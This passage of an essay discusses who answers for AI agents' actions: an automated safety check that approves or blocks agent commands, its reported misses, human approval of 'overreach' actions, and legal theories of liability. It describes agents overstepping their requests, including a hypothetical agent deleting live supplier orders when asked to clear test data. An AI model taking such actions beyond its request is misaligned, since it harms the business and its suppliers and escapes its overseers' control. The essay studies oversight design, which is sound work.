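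The check also overrides some of the user's decisions. Anthropic says the check sets aside standing rules that would let the agent run any Python program, because commands run under them would not be checked. It is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outsider. A user who wants to do that has to leave this mode or run the command herself.

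Blocking flagged actions can work better than asking people to approve them. In Yan's second group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and three actions that the tasks required, but left the decision to people, who approved 46 per cent of the overreach. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also the three required ones.

Some users still keep certain decisions for themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three Anthropic customers for *Running auto mode in production*. One of them, Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let the check approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto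 says "you're still responsible for what happens", so he verifies each step himself when the agent works on live systems.

These are satisfied customers in a company's promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. But Anthropic gives similar advice. It says the check doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

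### Who answers for what the check lets through?

Suppose a programmer at the company asks an agent to clear out some old test data, and the agent deletes the live list of supplier orders instead. Nobody has approved the deletion, and the automated check, like the one that missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, lets it through.

The programmer started the job and gave the agent access to live data. She has little excuse if she knew the vendor's advice about live systems and ignored it, but a better one if the program showed a notice and then started using the automated check without her choosing it. Her employer could have set a different default for everyone or turned the check off, and should have kept a backup. The vendor designed the check and made it the default, knowing that it would miss some dangerous commands.

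Kiener argues that all three can be answerable, because each contributed to the harm and each had some obligation to guard against it. He calls this an abundance of responsibility, the opposite of a gap. A small contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, but doesn't remove it. He suggests it may be appropriate to approach the person with the most responsibility first. This is sensible, but a supplier whose order has vanished may not know who that person is.

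*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes giving responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the scope of the request, and the user for knowingly overriding required warnings. Deleting live orders was clearly outside a request to clear out test data, so the provider would be responsible for it. If the programmer had written "clear out the old tables", the programmer and the provider could have a long dispute over whether the request covered the deletion.

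The law gives little guidance on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model provider, the tool vendors, the organisation using the agent and the human reviewer. No court has ruled on an agent's act as such. Until one does, much will depend on the contracts, which vendors usually write.

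Baum and colleagues leave open whether providers should share responsibility for the rules, for instance by supplying a default agenda. A vendor that turns on its own check for people who never chose it, and sets aside some of their rules, has already written part of the agenda and should be held responsible for that part.

### Making the organisation pay

A simpler approach would be to make the organisation that uses an agent pay for whatever harm the agent does. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, considers treating such an organisation like an employer. The organisation then couldn't avoid liability by citing its agent's "autonomy", just as an employer generally can't avoid it by saying that an employee made her own decision.

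The comparison with employers is legally difficult because an employer usually pays for a wrong that an employee has committed, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The law would have to place the duty on someone else or use strict liability, which doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. In 1944, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* applies his argument to AI companies.

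Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, an English law that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal strictly liable for the harm it does. The user would be the agent's keeper. But Krook sees a problem with agents that have never misbehaved, since a court would probably ask whether the user could have known the agent was dangerous.

Liability would matter most when an organisation's mistakes hurt other people. The company already has a good reason to ring suppliers about changed accounts, because it loses its own money if it pays a thief. Michigan's unemployment agency had less reason to check its accusations, because the people it wrongly accused bore much of the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that each wrong accusation cost such an agency 3,000 dollars in compensation, and that a 100-dollar review always caught the error. Reviewing accusations with more than a 1 in 30 chance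 of being wrong would then save the agency money on average.

But that assumes everyone wrongly accused makes a claim. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If the same share of the wrongly accused made claims, a wrong accusation would cost the agency an average of 150 dollars, and a 100-dollar review would pay for itself only if at least two in three accusations were wrong.

Payment also comes after the harm. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that liability gives organisations a reason to take care, but points out that something still has to stop the agent before it does harm. An organisation can also pay without explaining anything, and may even pay to avoid explaining.

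### What the warehouse worker is owed

A defender of the approval gate can object that none of these arrangements requires anyone to decide on the particular act. Baum and colleagues accept that a principal who delegates this much gives up control over each message and each refusal, but they argue that a theory of responsibility that demanded such control would guarantee a gap in responsibility. The defender can reply that someone may have been owed the decision the principal gave up.

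Suppose the expenses agent dismisses the warehouse worker who claimed for two separate nights at the same hotel. Nobody approved the dismissal, but it followed a rule that the finance director wrote carefully and inspects every three months. The director can tell him that the rule is sensible and is wrong in only 1 case in 500, and the company can apologise and pay him compensation. But nobody can tell him why they thought he was dishonest, because nobody had considered his case.

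Most people wouldn't want a court to convict them by formula, even if the formula were very accurate and the state compensated everyone it wrongly convicted. They would want someone to hear their side before deciding. Losing a job is less serious than going to prison, but it is serious enough to give people some claim to be heard first.

A careless approval doesn't satisfy that claim. If the clerk clicks "approve" without reading the report, nobody has thought about the worker then either, though the log makes it look as if somebody has. He is owed a person's attention, so requiring approval helps him only if the person approving actually considers his case.

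The person's decision could also come later. The company could suspend the dismissal for two weeks and let him ask someone to review the receipts. That might be enough if he knows he can ask and the reviewer is willing to change the outcome. It wouldn't help someone much if they didn't understand the letter or were afraid to complain, and a later review can't help anyone an agent has already killed.

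Many actions don't raise this problem. A supplier, for example, probably doesn't care whether anyone thought about a payment as long as it arrives. The defender's argument is strongest for actions that take something important from a particular person based on a judgement about him, such as a dismissal or an accusation of fraud. An agenda can list each of these as an escalation trigger. If the finance director leaves dismissals off the list, the dismissed worker can ask him why he thought they didn't need to go to a person.
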